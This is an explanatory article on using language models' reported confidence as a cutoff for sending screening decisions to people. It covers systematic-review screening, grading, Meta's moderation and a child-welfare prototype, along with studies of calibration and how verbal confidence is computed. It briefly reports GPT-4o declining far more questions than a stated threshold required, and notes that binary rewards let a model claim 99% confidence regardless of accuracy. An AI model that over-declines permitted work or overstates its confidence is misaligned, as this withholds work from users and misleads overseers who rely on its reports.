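# Language-model-reported confidence as a cutoff for automated screening: what the number can and cannot mean

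## How a confidence cutoff decides what a human sees

Automated screening uses software to make a decision about each of a large number of documents or applications, such as whether a review team should read a research abstract in full, whether a student's answer earns the mark, or whether a post breaks a platform's rules. Organisations increasingly use large language models for this work. These programs learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues, which lets them follow written instructions such as a list of eligibility criteria. The models make mistakes, but having people recheck every decision would lose the time the software saves. A common compromise is to ask the model how sure it is of each decision, accept those with confidence above a cutoff, and send the rest to a person.

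In medical research, a systematic review gathers the studies on one question, starting with a broad database search whose results reviewers screen by title and abstract. *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) cites field data with a median of 2,928 such records per review, of which about 1% reach the final synthesis. Suppose a team gives a model each abstract and the inclusion criteria, and asks for a decision and a confidence score. For one abstract, the model writes "exclude" and 0.93. The team's cutoff is 0.90, so the exclusion stands and no person reads the abstract. If the model had written "exclude" and 0.88, the abstract would have gone to a reviewer. If the study did belong in the review, later stages are unlikely to recover it, because the team obtains full texts only for records that passed screening.

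### The rule and its quantities

Write f(x) for the model's decision on case x, c(x) for the confidence that comes with it, and t for the cutoff. The rule is then:

- if c(x) ≥ t, accept f(x) without human review;
- if c(x) < t, refer x to a person.

Machine learning researchers call this selective prediction. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a pair of functions: a classifier that produces the answer and a selector that either lets the answer through or withholds it. The paper's score measures uncertainty, so answers pass when they score below the cutoff rather than above it, but the rule is otherwise the same.

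Two quantities describe the rule's effect on a stream of cases. Coverage is the share of all cases that the model decides alone, P(c(x) ≥ t). The accepted error rate, which papers call selective risk, is the share of these accepted cases that the model gets wrong, P(f(x) ≠ y | c(x) ≥ t), where y is the correct decision. Salem and colleagues define selective risk more generally as an average loss, which lets a user weight some kinds of mistake more heavily than others. The accepted error rate is the special case in which every mistake has a loss of 1.

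Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence are terms from diagnostic testing, and a real set of counts makes them easier to follow. Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, used two of Meta's Llama models to screen abstracts for a published review. To check the models, people independently labelled 150 randomly chosen records. The decisions of the better model, Llama 4 Scout, compared with the human labels as follows.

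| | Model: relevant | Model: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: relevant | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| People: not relevant | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| Total | 72 | 78 | 150 |

Prevalence is the share of cases that belong to the class of interest, here 80 of 150, or 53%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of those 80 cases that the model identifies, here 64, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the other 70 cases that the model correctly excludes, here 62, or 89%.

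The table includes all 150 records regardless of confidence, which is equivalent to a cutoff of zero. Coverage is 100% and the accepted error rate is 24 in 150, or 16%. Suppose, for illustration, that a higher cutoff sends 50 of these records to people, so coverage falls to 67%. If those 50 contain 12 of the 24 mistakes, the other 12 remain among the 100 accepted records, and the accepted error rate falls to 12%. But if the model's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 50 records would contain about 8 mistakes and the accepted 100 about 16. The accepted error rate would still be about 16%, even though people had read 50 abstracts. Raising a cutoff lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged, and it lowers the accepted error rate only to the extent that mistakes are concentrated below the cutoff.

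When few records are relevant, a model can have a low accepted error rate and still miss many of the relevant studies. In the table, 16 of the 78 "not relevant" decisions are wrong, about one in five, but the sample was unusually rich in relevant studies. *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used ten reviews in which 11.1% of records were relevant, and the five test sets of Kataoka and colleagues had between 0.5% and 2%. If Llama 4 Scout had the same sensitivity and specificity on such records, about 2.7% of its exclusions would be wrong at 11.1% prevalence and only about 0.2% at 1% prevalence, but it would still miss one relevant study in five in both cases. At 1% prevalence, a program that excluded every record would have an error rate of 1% and a sensitivity of zero. A team that cares about missed studies therefore has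 to look at sensitivity alongside the accepted error rate.

Wrong exclusions are also harder to catch than wrong inclusions. A reviewer who opens the full text will throw out a paper the model wrongly included, but nobody will notice a wrongly excluded one unless someone checks a sample of the exclusions.

### Where the confidence number can come from

The rule does not require c(x) to be a number the model writes. A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Three confidence signals are in common use. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) computed all three for one task, a yes-or-no judgement on whether a student's answer meets one item of a marking scheme.

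Reported confidence, called verbalized confidence in papers, is the number or phrase the model writes when asked how sure it is. Token probability is the probability the model gave to the token expressing its decision. In this study, if the verdict was yes, that is the combined probability of the various spellings of "yes". Self-consistency is the share of repeated answers to the same case that agree, measured here as the size of the majority in five runs.

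These signals use different scales, even when each has a maximum of 1. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues asked for reported confidence as a whole number from 1 to 10, then subtracted 1 and divided by 9. A reported 9 becomes 0.89, so a cutoff of 0.90 would accept only answers for which the model wrote 10. With five repeated answers and two possible verdicts, self-consistency can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, so the same cutoff would require all five answers to agree. A cutoff is therefore hard to interpret unless its signal and scale are also reported. The signal that best separates right decisions from wrong ones varies with the model and task, and has to be found by testing.

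### Rules in use and rules on paper

In the emergency-department review, Wang and colleagues prompted each model to end with a confidence score from 0 to 100% and flagged every record scored below 80% for a person to check. They screened 1,888 records this way, excluded 1,498 and passed 390 to full-text reading. A human reviewer also checked the outputs of both models and settled conflicts between them, so the final exclusions don't measure what the cutoff alone would have done.

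Liu and colleagues set a higher cutoff, 0.9, and sent the records below it to another model instead of a human. GPT-4.1-mini, the cheaper model, screened all 9,515 records and reported a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. The 12.96% that fell below the cutoff went to the more expensive GPT-4.1, so coverage was about 87%. This second screening raised the average F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of inclusions that are correct, from 0.552 to 0.563. The gain could hardly have been large, because the records above the cutoff kept whatever mistakes they had. Liu and colleagues chose 0.9 partly for budget reasons, weighing performance against the number of records to be re-evaluated and the cost of doing so.

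Kataoka and colleagues' browser tool lets the user choose the cutoff. The model gives each record a probability of inclusion, and the tool removes records below the cutoff. This probability differs slightly from confidence in a decision, because a confident exclusion gets a number near 0, whereas the model in the opening example gave 0.93. On the five test sets, the tool removed 49 to 88% of records without manual review and kept 94 to 100% of the relevant ones.

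*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier short-answer grading systems, which sent answers below a confidence threshold to human graders. One of them tuned the threshold on a development dataset to limit grading errors. In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) propose a system that grades 35 to 65% of answers by itself, depending on the dataset, and leaves the rest to teachers.

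### Meta's review queues

Content moderation is the largest setting in which a company has publicly described something like this rule. In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wrote that it was using language models to remove content from human review queues in certain circumstances, when it was "highly confident" that the content broke no rule. This was meant to free reviewers for posts that were more likely to violate. Meta did not say how it measured this confidence or where the cutoff lay. "Highly confident" could refer to a number that the model writes, a token probability, the output of a separate program, or a good record on past posts of the same type. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes a separate program for moderation, a trained classifier that estimates how far to trust the model's verdict, to help decide when a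 human should take over.

The same statement from Meta also describes cutoffs for removing posts. The company estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024, excluding those of large-scale spam, may have been mistakes. It responded in part by requiring its automated systems to be more confident before they removed a post. Requiring high confidence for removal protects people who post lawful and permitted things, while requiring it for clearing a post without review protects everyone else from what the model overlooked.

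Since then, models have quickly taken on more of the work. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would cut back on outside moderators and was testing new enforcement tools built on language models. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) confirmed that deployment had begun. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation, which found that by June language models had replaced people for half of all review requests and that Meta was aiming for 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. Employees had also been told to switch from Google's Gemini to Meta's own Muse Spark. Some insiders complained that the rollout was too fast and the performance metrics were insufficient, but Meta rejects this criticism.

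Meta's evidence for the change concerns averages. According to heise, the models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers in Meta's internal tests and caught 10% more violations. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) adds that the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers before deployment, and that people still make the decisions with the greatest consequences, such as final appeals over disabled accounts. It describes no confidence cutoff for individual posts. A better average is a good reason to prefer a model to a reviewer overall, but it doesn't show which of the model's decisions a person should check.

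*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta blamed automated protections in its network security systems, which had reacted to a tool reading profiles and posts in bursts. If Meta's explanation is right, the suspension was a mistake made without prior human review, but it is not evidence about language models or their confidence. A dispute in Brazil that same autumn is more relevant to when a case is referred to a human. Meta told the electoral court that a person would review, within two hours, any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Under that rule, a restriction goes to a human because the account belongs to a presidential campaign, however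 confident the software is.

### A table of cutoffs for child-welfare reports

*Agentic AI for Child Welfare Intake and Early Risk Identification* (Saha, Patra and Muthu, 2026) combines the two ideas and varies the cutoff with the stakes. Its prototype handles reports that a child may be in danger. Separate components, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, extract facts, score risk, check the data for gaps and look for bias. Each attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to its output, and a confidence below the cutoff stops the automatic process and sends the case to a human reviewer.

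The cutoffs run from 0.60, for extracting facts in a low-risk case, to 0.95, for the bias check in every case. For risk scoring, they rise from 0.65 for low-risk cases through 0.75 and 0.85 to 0.90 for critical ones. Requiring more confidence where a mistake would do more harm is sensible, but the risk-scoring component also determines the risk level. If it mistakes a critical case for a low-risk one, the case may be held only to the low-risk cutoff, and would then pass with a confidence of 0.70 when it should have gone to a caseworker.

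Saha and colleagues call the values illustrative and say they did not derive them from empirical tests or expert consensus. They ran the prototype on more than 30 synthetic scenarios and counted a run as a success if the workflow behaved as designed, for instance if a low score stopped the process. These tests show that the routing works, but they did not measure whether a reported 0.90 accompanies sound judgements about children more often than a reported 0.60 does. Saha and colleagues say that production use would require calibration on real cases.

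### Four readings of "0.93"

The number in the opening example can mean at least four things, and people who write about such systems easily switch between them without noticing. Wang and colleagues describe their score as the model's self-assessed confidence and add that it does not come from a statistical calculation. This treats 0.93 as the model's report of an internal state that corresponds to being fairly sure. That reading is correct if the number depends on whatever made the model choose "exclude", and it could be correct even for a model that is sure but usually wrong.

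If a confidence of 0.93 is read as the probability of being right, outsiders can check it without looking inside the model. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, writing about grading, say that 80% of predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. It is a property of groups of decisions, so a single abstract can neither confirm nor refute it. Checking it requires collecting many decisions at 0.93 and counting how many were correct.

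A more modest reading treats confidence only as a rank, so that an exclusion at 0.93 is more likely to be right than one at 0.88, whatever the true rates are. How well confidence separates right from wrong decisions is called discrimination. Confidence can be accurate as a probability and useless as a rank, or the reverse. A model that writes 0.93 for every abstract and is right 93% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives a team no way to choose which abstracts to read. Another model might write 0.97 whenever it is right and 0.93 whenever it is wrong. Those numbers are badly off as probabilities, but a cutoff at 0.95 would catch every mistake.

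In the remaining reading, 0.93 is permission to skip review, and the software acts on this reading. The number's effect depends on the cutoff somebody chose, so the same number can lead to different actions. An "exclude" at 0.85 would have cleared the cutoff of Wang and colleagues, while Liu and colleagues would have sent it to a second model. In the child-welfare prototype, a risk score with a confidence of 0.85 goes forward if the case counts as high-risk but stops for a caseworker if it counts as critical.

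## Where the reported number comes from

Wang and colleagues called their score the model's self-assessed confidence, which assumes that the model evaluates its own answer. There are two main accounts of what happens when a model writes a number such as 0.93. In the first, the model imitates the way people write about certainty. Its training text contains many phrases like "I'm 95% sure", and it produces the kind of number that usually appears in them. In the second, the model forms an internal evaluation of its answer, and the number is a readout of that evaluation. The second account, unlike the first, predicts that altering the evaluation inside the model should change the number even if the question and answer stay the same.

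The form of the numbers suggests that models imitate how people state confidence. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) collected reported confidence from four models on five datasets and found only multiples of five, mostly between 80% and 100%. People round in the same way. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traced the numbers to training data. For each answer, it retrieved ten training examples that resembled the question and answer and ten that resembled the confidence statement, then compared how strongly each set influenced the confidence the model wrote. Examples about the subject did not consistently have more influence than examples that only expressed certainty or doubt, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

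The reported number could still be a readout of the model's evaluation of its answer. A model could learn from people which numbers to use and then choose among them according to that evaluation, just as someone who only ever says 80, 90 or 95% may have good reasons for choosing one over another. Finding out whether a model does this requires interfering with its computation.

### Tracing the number through Gemma 3

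Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how a model reports its confidence in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internal computations outsiders can read and alter. They collected the model's short answers to trivia questions, then showed it each question with its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

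For every token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises it through 62 layers. A token's activations can draw on earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention, but never on later ones. This makes it possible to test when the model evaluates its answer. The prompt has a line break directly after the answer, before any request for a rating, and ends with a colon, where the model produces the rating. Changing the activations at the line break should change the rating if the model has already evaluated its answer by then, but not if it does so only on request.

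Kumaran and colleagues used steering to test whether a direction in the model's activations controls the rating. They averaged the activations for 25 answers with the highest ratings and subtracted the average for 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference could not simply reflect whether an answer was right. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model processed other questions. At the line break, adding it raised the rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token directly after the line break, which served as a control, had no effect.

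The researchers used patching to test whether the line break holds enough information to produce the rating. They replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, which pushed confident ratings down to the lowest class, and then restored the original activations at a single position. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token recovered none. Because the recovery was partial, other positions must contribute too. In a companion test, overwriting the line break alone with average activations partly disrupted the ratings.

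The activations at the line break carry information about confidence, not only the content of the answer, from which later layers could work out a rating. The researchers tested this by swapping these activations between questions. A confidently rated answer's rating fell when it received the activations from a doubtful one, and a doubtful answer's rating rose when the swap went the other way. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had much less effect.

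The last experiment blocked attention between chosen tokens to find the route the information takes. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than blocking the control token did. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with the effect occurring in earlier layers. The information seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. In the longer prompt, blocking the direct path from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between.

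These results support the view that the model evaluates its answer before anyone asks for its confidence, then retrieves that evaluation later. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the evaluation forms automatically during answering. However, the model was reading an answer pasted back into a prompt that presented it as the model's own. They argue that this is equivalent to answering, because activations depend only on the preceding text, but the preceding text differed between the two situations. The pattern at the line break also appeared on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In Magistral, overwriting the line break had no effect, apparently because the reasoning text carried the same information.

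### More than token probability, but no more accurate

The reported number seems to reflect more than the answer's token probabilities. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) found only a weak correlation between the two kinds of confidence. For one GPT model, the relationship was clear on one dataset and almost absent on another. In Gemma, Kumaran and colleagues found that six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as the mean and the minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Interfering with the token just before the answer, whose activations produce the first answer token, did not change the ratings.

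The reported number therefore reflects more than token probability, but it need not be a better guide to whether the answer is right, because the 38% refers to variation in the ratings, not in correctness. Gemma's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the average token log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

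A related experiment, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models act on such signals. Four models answered 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each, then received the same questions with the added option of not answering. Both token-based confidence and reported confidence from the first round predicted which questions a model would decline in the second, and in all four models each measure improved the prediction made from the other alone. The researchers also steered activations in Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. The model declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest low-confidence steering and 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering.

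This is good evidence that the internal signals affect what the model does. They were much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A simple classifier trained on Gemma's activations just before the answer reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and token-based confidence reached 0.62. Both figures come from one model on one difficult test, and GPT-4o's token-based confidence scored 0.90 on similar questions. Still, they show that a signal can strongly influence what a model does and be a poor guide to whether the model is right.

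Putting the cutoff in the prompt and letting the model decide when to refer a case influences the model, but it is not equivalent to applying the rule c(x) ≥ t. In the same study, the researchers told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, and GPT-4o was far more cautious than the instruction required. On questions where its token-based confidence was 80%, it declined about half the time even when the stated threshold was only 46%.

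### What is lost before the number appears

In smaller models, the report can be nearly empty while the activations are informative. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions and requested a confidence percentage with each answer. The model was right 57.2% of the time, but 97.7% of its confidence reports were at or near the maximum. Cacioli compared three signals on the same questions:

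| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Reported confidence | 0.554 |
| Entropy of the first answer token (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens) | 0.701 |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.619 to 0.837 |

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, in this case whether an answer is correct. Its score depended on which position in the model the activations came from. The highest figure is the best of six positions, and the one Cacioli treats as primary scored 0.805. Even so, the comparison somewhat favors the activations, because the probe was trained on 2,000 questions with known answers, while the model had to turn its activations into a number without that training. The probe's result shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model can report it.

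The tests differed in several ways, which may explain why this result seems at odds with the 0.59 for the larger Gemma. Cacioli's best probe read the activations at the end of the answer. The other study's probe read them before the answer, and its multiple-choice questions were written to be hard. How well a probe can predict correctness from a model's activations evidently depends on the task and on where the probe reads them.

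In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) offer a geometric explanation of the loss. They fitted two probes to the activations of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often the model would get a question right over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would report. Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). In the Qwen model they analyse in most detail, the similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the activations' position along one direction gave almost no information about their position along the other.

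The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar, who used a different method to find the directions, measured a similarity of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its chances of solving a problem, and as low as −0.63 when it had to rate them and solve the problem in the same response. They call this reasoning contamination and advise separating the two tasks. However, the combined prompt they print asks for the rating before the solution. Screening prompts often ask for the decision first, as Wang and colleagues' did, so it is uncertain whether the reversal would occur with those prompts.

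Kumaran and colleagues find that the reported number comes from a real internal evaluation, while Miao and Ungar find that it is almost unrelated to accuracy. Both can be right, because the number may faithfully reflect an evaluation that is itself only loosely connected to being correct. The studies also asked for confidence at different stages. Gemma rated an existing answer, while Miao and Ungar's models mostly rated a problem they had not yet solved.

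Miao and Ungar then corrected the model's reported confidence. They used the accuracy probe to estimate the right confidence for each question and steered the model until it wrote roughly that number. They scored the result with expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, giving more weight to bins with more answers. On mathematics problems, the Llama model's error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points and the Mistral model's from 35.1 to 3.3. The method needs questions with known answers, access to the activations, and 50 generated ratings per question, so a team using a commercial model through its ordinary interface cannot apply it. A team that could apply it would have little need for the written number, because the probe already supplies the estimate.

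### How training changes the number

After learning to predict text, a model usually goes through further training before release. In preference training, people or other models rate its responses, and it learns to produce highly rated ones. Miao and Ungar cite earlier studies in which preference training and training on instructions raised reported confidence towards the top of the scale. Their own results are consistent with this for two of three models. Llama 3.1 8B reported average confidences between 45 and 52 on four datasets before this later training, and the released version reported 88. Qwen's averages were between 60 and 67 before and 88 after, while Mistral's hardly changed.

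They suggest that the later training leaves the internal signal intact and damages only the model's ability to report it, because steering directions from the earlier models still changed the numbers the released models reported. But those directions were for reported confidence, so the result shows that the number can still be raised or lowered, not how much information about accuracy remains. Other kinds of training can also separate a model's internal signal from the confidence it expresses. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, changed models' internal confidence without necessarily changing how decisively they wrote.

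Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward, creates a different problem. The usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and nothing discourages a model from writing 99% every time. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome. If q is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

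R = z − (q − z)².

Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q. The expected reward is 2pq − q², which equals p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. For example, if p = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.49, while stating 1 gives 0.40.

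Without the reward for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest probabilities, but even with the correctness reward, an honest 50% answer would earn about −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded penalty, suitably weighted, avoids this problem.

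In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create real uncertainty. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
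|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training. On other datasets, the error was half what it was before training, but it still averaged 21 percentage points, which is large. Instructing the model trained on correctness alone to reason about its uncertainty was less effective, reducing its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

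Training a model to report its confidence can easily fail, as Cacioli's attempt shows. He preregistered the plan, including the results that would make him stop. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence it would be trained to write, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model false answers, he kept only the 1,107 questions on which its most frequent answer was correct. Training lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy by 7.6 points, so he ended the trial, as the preregistered rules required.

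The filter had removed nearly every example of low confidence, so the model learned to write 95% whatever the question. In an exploratory second run, Cacioli restored the questions it had removed, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same confidence values, randomly reassigned among the questions, stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the match between question and confidence. But the successful model almost always wrote either 5% or 95%, so any cutoff between those values would accept the same half of its answers, and 77.1% of the answers at 95% were right. Overall accuracy fell about 7.5 points from its level before training, as it had with the filter in place, so the wrong answers in the second training set are unlikely to be the main reason. Cacioli says the result needs replication.

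### Is there a degree of belief to report?

Training with a scoring rule rewards a model for giving numbers that match outcomes, whether or not they describe any state of the model, so it is less clear that the numbers are "reports". In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examine whether models have credences, or degrees of belief. They first argue that researchers who say a model is 75% confident generally mean it literally. Many of these researchers want honest models and worry that a model could be well calibrated simply by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if producing good probabilities differs from having confidence.

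They consider it plausible but unproven that models have credences. A model's own statements are weak evidence, since it learned to write like people who have beliefs. Probes that recover a sentence's truth from activations are better evidence, but information about truth need not be a belief. For example, a state resembling desire could correlate with truth and allow the same predictions.

Their third argument applies even if credences exist. A model usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so the 0.93 it writes is one of several numbers it might have written. The user can also make unlikely tokens more or less likely to appear by changing settings such as temperature. Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness, but that too is the user's choice and not a fact about the model's beliefs. Adding up the token probabilities of different spellings of "yes",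 as Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues did for grading, is a sensible way to get a confidence signal. It is a flawed measure of belief, though, because it leaves out the probability of words like "perhaps" and can change when someone rephrases the question.

Keeling and Street wrote that no known mechanism guaranteed a link between a model's credences and its answers. The two later studies by Kumaran and colleagues describe part of such a mechanism. In Gemma, an internal state that forms before the model is asked for a confidence rating influences that rating, and steering confidence changes whether the model answers. Keeling and Street treat credences as states that help to explain behaviour, so on their view these findings strengthen the case that models have credences. The findings don't settle the question, because a state could have both effects without representing a probability that the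 answer is true.

A model can report its confidence faithfully and still be wrong about the abstract, so faithful reporting alone is not enough for screening. In the multiple-choice test of Gemma 3 27B, a perfect readout of what the probe found before the model answered would have ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about six times in ten. A cutoff depends on how often decisions with a given reported confidence are correct, so 0.93 does not justify a cutoff if all we know is that it accurately reports the model's state.

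## The reported number read as a probability of being right

A model that only imitates how people write about certainty can still be useful for screening if its numbers match how often its decisions are right.

### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence q that it reports,

P(f(x) = y | c(x) = q) = q.

Real models fall short of this, and researchers mostly use two scores to measure the gap. Suppose a model makes ten decisions, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6.

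| Reported confidence | Decisions | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Suppose a model reports 0.9 confidence on five decisions and 0.6 on another five, and gets four right in each group. Accuracy is 0.8 in both groups, so confidence is off by 0.1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its group's share of the decisions, which gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. At 0.9, the four right decisions contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81. At 0.6, the right ones contribute 0.16 each and the wrong one contributes 0.36. The total over ten decisions is 1.85, so the Brier score is 0.185. Zero is the best result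 on both scores.

The model's actual numbers were worse than a constant 0.8, which would have given an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. Brier (1950) made the same kind of comparison when he introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. In his example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19, while giving rain a 30% chance every day, which matched how often it rained, would have scored 0.42. (He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice those on today's scale.) He also compared 85 forecasts with the weather that followed and found that it rained about half the time when forecasters had given rain a chance of 80% or more.

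ECE depends on how the analyst groups the confidence values. If the ten decisions above went into a single bin, the average confidence would be 0.75, the share right 0.8, and the ECE only 0.05. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, explain that when confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, no method can reliably estimate the exact ECE from a limited number of cases. Language models that write mostly multiples of five partly avoid this problem, because many decisions share the same value and an analyst can treat each value as its own bin.

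Wide bins are especially risky for a cutoff. In an example adapted from the same paper, a model makes 300 right decisions at a confidence of 0.74 and 100 wrong ones at 0.76. In a bin from 0.7 to 0.8, the average confidence is 0.745 and 75% of the decisions are right, so the model looks almost perfectly calibrated. But a cutoff of 0.75 accepts only the 100 wrong decisions. Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure called cutoff calibration error, which is the largest mismatch over any range of confidence values, including the range from a cutoff up to 1. In this example it is 0.195, while the binned ECE is 0.005.

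### Which group, and right by what standard?

Every decision belongs to many groups, and the model may be more accurate in some than in others. Suppose a model excludes 1,000 records, reporting a confidence of 0.9 for each, and 900 of these exclusions are right. Of these records, 800 have an abstract, and the model is right on 760 of them (95%). The other 200 have only a title, and it is right on 140 (70%). The model is perfectly calibrated across all 1,000 exclusions, but 0.9 is far too high for those based on a title alone.

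The same event fits into many classes, "from which different probabilities will result", as Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 in a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives an example for language models. A model could be overconfident about citations to academic papers and underconfident about US state capitals, but still be perfectly calibrated over both kinds of question together. The paper therefore aims for calibration within many overlapping groups at once.

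Narrower groups help only up to a point. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) discusses a forecast of whether a woman called Alice will die within a year. A group matching everything known about Alice would have too few people to estimate a rate, so the forecaster has to choose which facts to use. Similarly, screening teams could look separately at old papers, short abstracts and unusual study designs, but each split leaves fewer checked cases per group.

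Papers disagree about how serious this problem is. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) examines the claim that a calibrated risk score means the same thing for everyone who receives it. It objects that people who make this claim assume that the group they checked is the one that determines an individual's probability. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* implies that this is a problem for theories on which each event has one true probability, which its own account of probabilities as predictions does not need. Under either position, a screening team has to say which group its figure describes, even though it does not have to find the one true probability that an exclusion is right, because another group could put the same exclusion on the other side of the cutoff.

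The team also has to define "right". An abstract can look relevant enough for a person to request the full paper, which then turns out not to qualify. If the model included that abstract, it was right by the standard of abstract screening but wrong by the standard of the finished review. A reported 0.9 can't be read as a frequency until the team has specified both the group and the standard.

### The cutoff that a true probability would justify

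If the team knew the true probability that a decision is right, costs would determine the cutoff. Let an accepted mistake cost C_e and a review by a person cost C_r, and assume for now that the reviewer always gets the case right. A decision with probability p of being right has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_e if the software accepts it. Accepting it is cheaper than reviewing it when

(1 − p)C_e < C_r, or equivalently p > 1 − C_r/C_e.

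If a mistake costs 100 and a review costs 2, the software should accept only decisions with p above 0.98. Accepting a decision has an expected cost of 7 when p is 0.93 and 1 when p is 0.99, compared with 2 for a review.

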